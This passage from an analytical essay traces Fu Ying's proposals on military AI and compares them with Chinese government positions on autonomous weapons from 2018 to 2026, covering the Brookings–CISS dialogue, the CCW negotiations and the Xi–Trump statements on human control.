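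That munition does not count as "acceptable" either, because the Chinese glossary requires that people be able to intervene in acceptable weapons at any time. So a weapon that flies out of radio contact can fall outside both categories, and an army would want such a weapon when an enemy is jamming its signals.

The two sides also define human control differently. The Chinese experts take it to mean that people confirm critical steps, including the moment before a strike. The American definition requires an informed decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and a trained operator. A conditionally automated munition fails the Chinese definition, but it might pass the American one if the person who launched it knew the area well. An operator who approves a mark on a screen in two seconds formally meets the Chinese definition but not the American one.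 Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, acknowledges this problem in another reply to Sisson, writing that the human role often shrinks to formal approval or symbolic oversight.

### From weapons to crises

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on the rounds held so far, but its authors are all Chinese and it does not commit anyone at Brookings to its views. It moves some way from rules for a single weapon towards ways of handling an accident. Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a channel solely for finding out whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. The two sides would quickly share when it happened, which sector it affected, any signs of deception, how confident they were about who was responsible and what they had done to contain it. The channel would help with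 the false missile launchers in Fu's second worry, provided each side believed the other.

Sun's chapter covers nuclear weapons. The experts had already agreed that people must make the final decision in this area, and the two presidents endorsed that principle in November 2024. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. Fu reasoned the same way in 2020 about AI weapons in general, accepting that the technology would enter the system and proposing to fix the points at which a person must decide.

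CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, held four parallel meetings with Europeans in 2024 and 2025 that dealt more directly with the speed of decisions. In one scenario, software that advises commanders misidentifies a civilian ship. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Security* (2026) recommends slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages and leaving the final authority with people. A navy under missile attack is unlikely to slow its decisions unilaterally. The advice is more realistic for peacetime encounters at sea or in the air, where Kahl has proposed that China and the United States promise to require human approval before any weapon fires.

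### What changed in Fu's view

A month after the first meeting in Beijing, Fu told the New Economy Forum that American fear of China came partly from a misreading of its 2017 plan for AI. She said the plan's goal was for China to become one of the world's innovation centres, not the only one. She was already warning that decoupling would hurt both countries, but she thought better translations and prompt explanations could reduce the mistrust. The dangers she described in detail in the December 2020 essay were mostly technical, and she presented cooperation between the two governments as the way to manage them.

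In Paris in February 2025, Fu gave the politics much more weight. She said most people in China saw two levels of AI safety: how people apply the technology and how it develops. She added geopolitical interference as "a third level of concern" and blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress. She now treated bad relations as part of the problem, where earlier she had treated them as an obstacle to solving it. According to CISS, Fu also recalled telling Kissinger and Schmidt in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". Her published notes for the 2019 forum include the question of whether the two countries would use technology to hurt each other, but not this answer. She may have given it in the discussion, but the notes do not show that she held so stark a view then.

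Her essay in *Horizons*, which mentions a Chinese policy of September 2025, is even more critical. In it, Fu writes that the American administration discourages high-technology cooperation and shows little willingness to discuss AI governance with China. Yet she calls the progress of the talks with Brookings encouraging, and she describes the same rules as in 2020, which are to build the law of war into the weapons and keep them away from civilian infrastructure.

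The talks support part of her diagnosis. Xiao Qian said in January 2025 that new sanctions sometimes made the dialogue harder. But Schneider noted at the same event that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while the American participants were still waiting for comparable public statements from China. In her later account, Fu writes a lot about Washington's part in the mistrust and very little about Beijing's.

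## How the proposal was received and how it compares with Chinese policy

Readers abroad have used the 2019 essay mainly as evidence of how Chinese experts think about AI and security. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association relied on it most, citing Fu in six of the 34 notes in its July 2019 paper. The association wrote the paper for a workshop organised by the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, the Stimson Center and the UN's disarmament office, so her arguments reached foreign specialists in English soon after publication, labelled "A Chinese Perspective". The association repeated her claims about battlefield advantage and uncertainty without testing either.

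The translation by Brian Tse and Jeffrey Ding helped spread the essay, partly through Ding's newsletter *ChinAI*. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) cite the newsletter for Fu's principles. They mention the principles in one sentence, as a sign that she cared about safe and controllable AI as early as 2019, and do not discuss her military argument. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, surveyed Chinese weapons and diplomacy without mentioning Fu in the main text, although Brookings published the survey while holding talks with her centre. None of these works shows that the essay changed any government's policy.

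### How far Fu speaks for China

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety. It started in February 2025 on the margins of the Paris AI summit. Fu announced there and in a newspaper article that it was China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues therefore call her its "clear public champion", though the network's website does not name her. Fu wrote that the network had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government gave it or what the relationship is.

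Singer and colleagues think people in Fu Ying's position can influence policy. Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to senior officials, and Tsinghua has unusually good connections. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, held a study session on AI whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues read this as a sign that leaders were listening to concerns about advanced AI. But they judge that the network represents a minority position and that Chinese AI policy remains heavily focused on growth and competitiveness.

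This evidence has little to do with weapons. The document the network presented in Paris contains a request that countries stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, but nothing on what armies may build. The Central Military Commission, a separate part of the state that commands the armed forces, makes those decisions, and it had published no AI strategy when Kania wrote. Fu made her career in the foreign ministry, so she is probably a good guide to how China wants to discuss military AI with foreigners, but a much poorer guide to what its generals intend.

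### The ban China proposed in 2018

The Chinese government had taken a position on autonomous weapons before Fu wrote her essay, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol like the existing one on blinding laser weapons. Its April 2018 paper omitted that support, as Elsa Kania pointed out at the time in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. The Chinese delegation still called for a ban a few days after releasing the paper.

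When campaigners asked what the ban would cover, the delegation replied that China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production, according to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty. That was still more than other military powers would accept. At the same meeting, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law.

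A ban on use lets every state keep its arsenal, so each state must trust its enemies not to use theirs in wartime. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but not its possession, and several parties continued to stockpile it.

China's definition made the ban narrower still. It set the five conditions that the CISS glossary later repeated, including that nobody can stop the weapon and that it kills indiscriminately. A weapon with an off switch would therefore fall outside the ban. Kania observed that no army seems to want a weapon it cannot stop, and that a weapon with indiscriminate effects would already break the rule of distinction. In Kania's view, the definition let China appear to support the campaign for a ban while continuing to develop a broad range of autonomous weapons.

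In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China kept the same five features and again cited the blinding-laser protocol as a model. It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, which have all five features, and regulate "acceptable" ones through measures each country would choose for itself. China warned that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence.

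Fu and the Chinese government formally disagree about banning AI weapons, but their positions are close in practice. Fu wrote in 2020 that states were unlikely to agree on a total ban and should apply existing law instead. The government has proposed a ban, but it would cover only a kind of weapon that nobody seems to be building and leave the rest to national rules. A ban this narrow could still have some value as a precedent, since states have never banned any kind of autonomous weapon as such, though it would be a better precedent if it covered weapons that armies wanted to buy.

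### The position paper of December 2021

The official text closest to Fu's ideas is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, presented it at the CCW's sixth review conference. The state news agency Xinhua (2021) reported that Li called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention.

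In the paper, China asks countries, "especially major countries", to use military AI prudently, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and to "enhance self-restraint" in research and development. The Chinese delegation had expressly left development out of its ban in 2018, so the request for self-restraint covers an earlier stage of a weapon's life. But it is only a request, and China accepts in the same paper that countries will go on developing advanced weapons for legitimate defence.

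The table compares the paper with the 2019 principles and with what Fu wrote in December 2020, after three meetings with the American experts.

| Subject | Fu's principles, 2019 | Fu's essay, 2020 | Chinese government, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Peace | Both teams saw a need for restraint in the military field | Self-restraint in research and development; no pursuit of absolute advantage |
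| Human control | Security, which also means safety | Armies should respect the initiative of human commanders | Weapons under human control, which people can suspend at any time |
| Law | Rule of law | AI-enabled weapons should comply with existing law | New weapons must comply with the law of war |
| Data | No separate principle | States should check the quality of training data | States should restrict the military use of AI data |

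The proposal's wording is close to that of Chinese policy in several places. The similarity on data is the most interesting, because data is a less obvious subject for a short diplomatic paper than peace or law. The Chinese and American experts had made "off-limits data" one of their topics by late 2020, and the Chinese government took up military data about a year later. Members of the Chinese team could have passed the idea to the government, since they included the secretary-general of the arms control association and engineers from a state-owned defence company.

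None of this proves that Fu's group influenced Chinese policy. Officials and scholars in Beijing use the same stock phrases, and Xi had already spoken of security and shared benefits in AI in 2018. The government could have written its sentence on data without help from Fu's group, and that sentence does not specify which data states should restrict. The documents show borrowing only in the other direction, with the 2024 glossary of Tsinghua CISS citing the government's 2022 working paper.

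If Fu is right that a lead in AI quickly becomes an overwhelming military advantage, the leading state has the most to lose by complying with the official request not to seek absolute advantage. It could also easily avoid the request by describing the advantage it seeks as less than absolute. Observers could check compliance with limits tied to specific places, such as the regions without AI weapons that the experts discussed, or the dams and nuclear power plants that Fu later gave as examples. The 2021 paper does not list any protected places.

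### From 2023 to 2025

Most of the foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) concerns civilian technology. In its one sentence on armed forces, the ministry asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. Each of Fu's six principles, from human well-being to help for developing countries, can be matched to something in the initiative, but most of the shared terms are ones that many governments use.

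In the same text, China objects to "exclusive groups" and to technological monopolies that disrupt the supply of AI. In Paris sixteen months later, Fu made a similar complaint about geopolitical interference. In this case the official wording came first, so Fu may simply have been repeating her government's position.

The defence ministry has used this language too. Its spokesman Wu Qian called on major countries to be cautious and said that weapons should always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*. The statement matters because the ministry speaks publicly for the armed forces, though a spokesman's answer is not a military order.

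In April 2025 China submitted a text to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*. It repeated the call to avoid absolute military advantage and prevent an arms race, and it proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk. It omitted three of the more demanding requests from the 2021 paper: self-restraint in research and development, the ability to suspend a weapon at any time, and limits on military data. China's 2022 working paper had repeated the first two but not the limits on data. China refers to the 2021 paper with approval, so it has not withdrawn these requests.

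By November 2025, China was emphasizing procedure. In a *Working paper* (2025) for the annual CCW meeting, it called the convention the most appropriate forum, hoped for "substantive progress as soon as possible", and defended a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It did not ask for a ban or a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

### Calls for limits and the weapons China develops

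The main criticism is that China calls for limits abroad while its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), pursue AI weapons at home. Kania's survey of April 2020 is the fullest early statement of this criticism. The PLA's official dictionary had an entry for "AI weapon" in 2011. China's 2017 national AI plan called for military uses of AI, including in command decisions and equipment. That same year, Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up "military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the forces. Old tanks and aircraft have reportedly been converted to run by remote control or with some autonomy. A senior designer at a state missile company expected future cruise missiles to have "a very high level of AI and autonomy".

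China's drone exports strengthen the criticism, because a promise not to use autonomous weapons would not bind China's customers even if China kept it. In October 2019 China told a UN committee that a binding instrument was necessary to prevent "automated killing by machines". The next month the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including targeted strikes. Kania thought Esper probably meant a product of the company Ziyan. By Kania's account, Chinese companies had by then made more than 90 percent of armed drone sales.

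Kania cautioned that there was no direct proof that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully matched its own definition of an AI weapon, and that Chinese media reports may exaggerate on purpose. Kania also found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other armies to remove people from decisions. The party's wish for absolute command over its forces may even discourage it from handing power to machines.

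Those findings are more than six years old and cannot establish what the PLA has today. They do show that China's actions did not match its words from the start, although the PLA's programmes did not strictly contradict the 2018 position, because China had never offered to stop development. The 2021 call for self-restraint in research sets a stricter standard, but outsiders have little evidence for judging whether China meets it. Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent of the Pentagon directive that governs autonomy in American weapons.

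Chinese planners answer that they fear falling behind. In its July 2019 defence white paper, the government described "risks from technology surprise and a growing technological generation gap". Kania gives this fear some weight, noting that China may have redoubled its efforts because the United States announced its Third Offset Strategy, a programme to keep a military lead through new technology. But Washington can cite the same fear as an equally good excuse.

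China's defenders can also point out that other major powers behave the same way. Kania wrote that the major militaries were all unwilling to accept serious constraints. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* report that Israel and the United States had by 2026 used AI-enabled targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. This is a fair reply to the charge that China is unusually cynical, but it does not help the proposals, because their request that "major countries" hold back applies to China too.

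### Geneva and Shenzhen in 2026

In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. That November, at the CCW's seventh review conference in Geneva, a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

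The text was scaled back over the last two days. The protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, and at around two in the morning on 21 November the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to a mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the compromise gives countries two years to suggest rules, which may be binding or optional.

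Accounts differ on who was to blame. Løvold, who wants a treaty, holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Diplomats quoted by the *Guardian* accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the American delegates had sought consensus, though the United States remained reluctant to accept binding rules.

Bot Mutiny relays that China was among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. This position went further than China's paper of the previous November and was closer to the majority's than the United States' was. It also carried little risk once Russia had refused to negotiate, because nobody could then find out which weapons China would have let a protocol cover. If China had insisted on its five features, the protocol would have changed very little.

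Xi and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen the same week. The governments' published statements contain less than officials said afterwards. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. In Geneva, American delegates said only that the presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons.

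The November 2024 understanding was narrower but firmer. Both governments put in writing that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover every military decision, but it would require only that a person be involved, not that they have control.

The two governments may be able to settle such wording in their official dialogue on AI. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. The channel resembles the one Qi Haotian proposed in the CISS volume that year, though there is no evidence that the governments took the idea from that volume.

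According to Yang, Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute said in a 2026 lecture at Tsinghua that a global convention was unrealistic for now. He still saw broad agreement that the law of war applies to AI weapons, that people must keep control over the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command. Geiss wanted the United States and China to discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. The two armies could keep the weapons they already own under such a moratorium, but they would first have to agree on the thresholds.

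At the same event Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said that China and the United States should lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe. Fu had made much the same argument in November 2019. Chinese diplomats, however, formally prefer to work through the United Nations and by broad consensus, which after Geneva leaves Russia able to veto any rule that Beijing and Washington might be ready to accept along with other countries.
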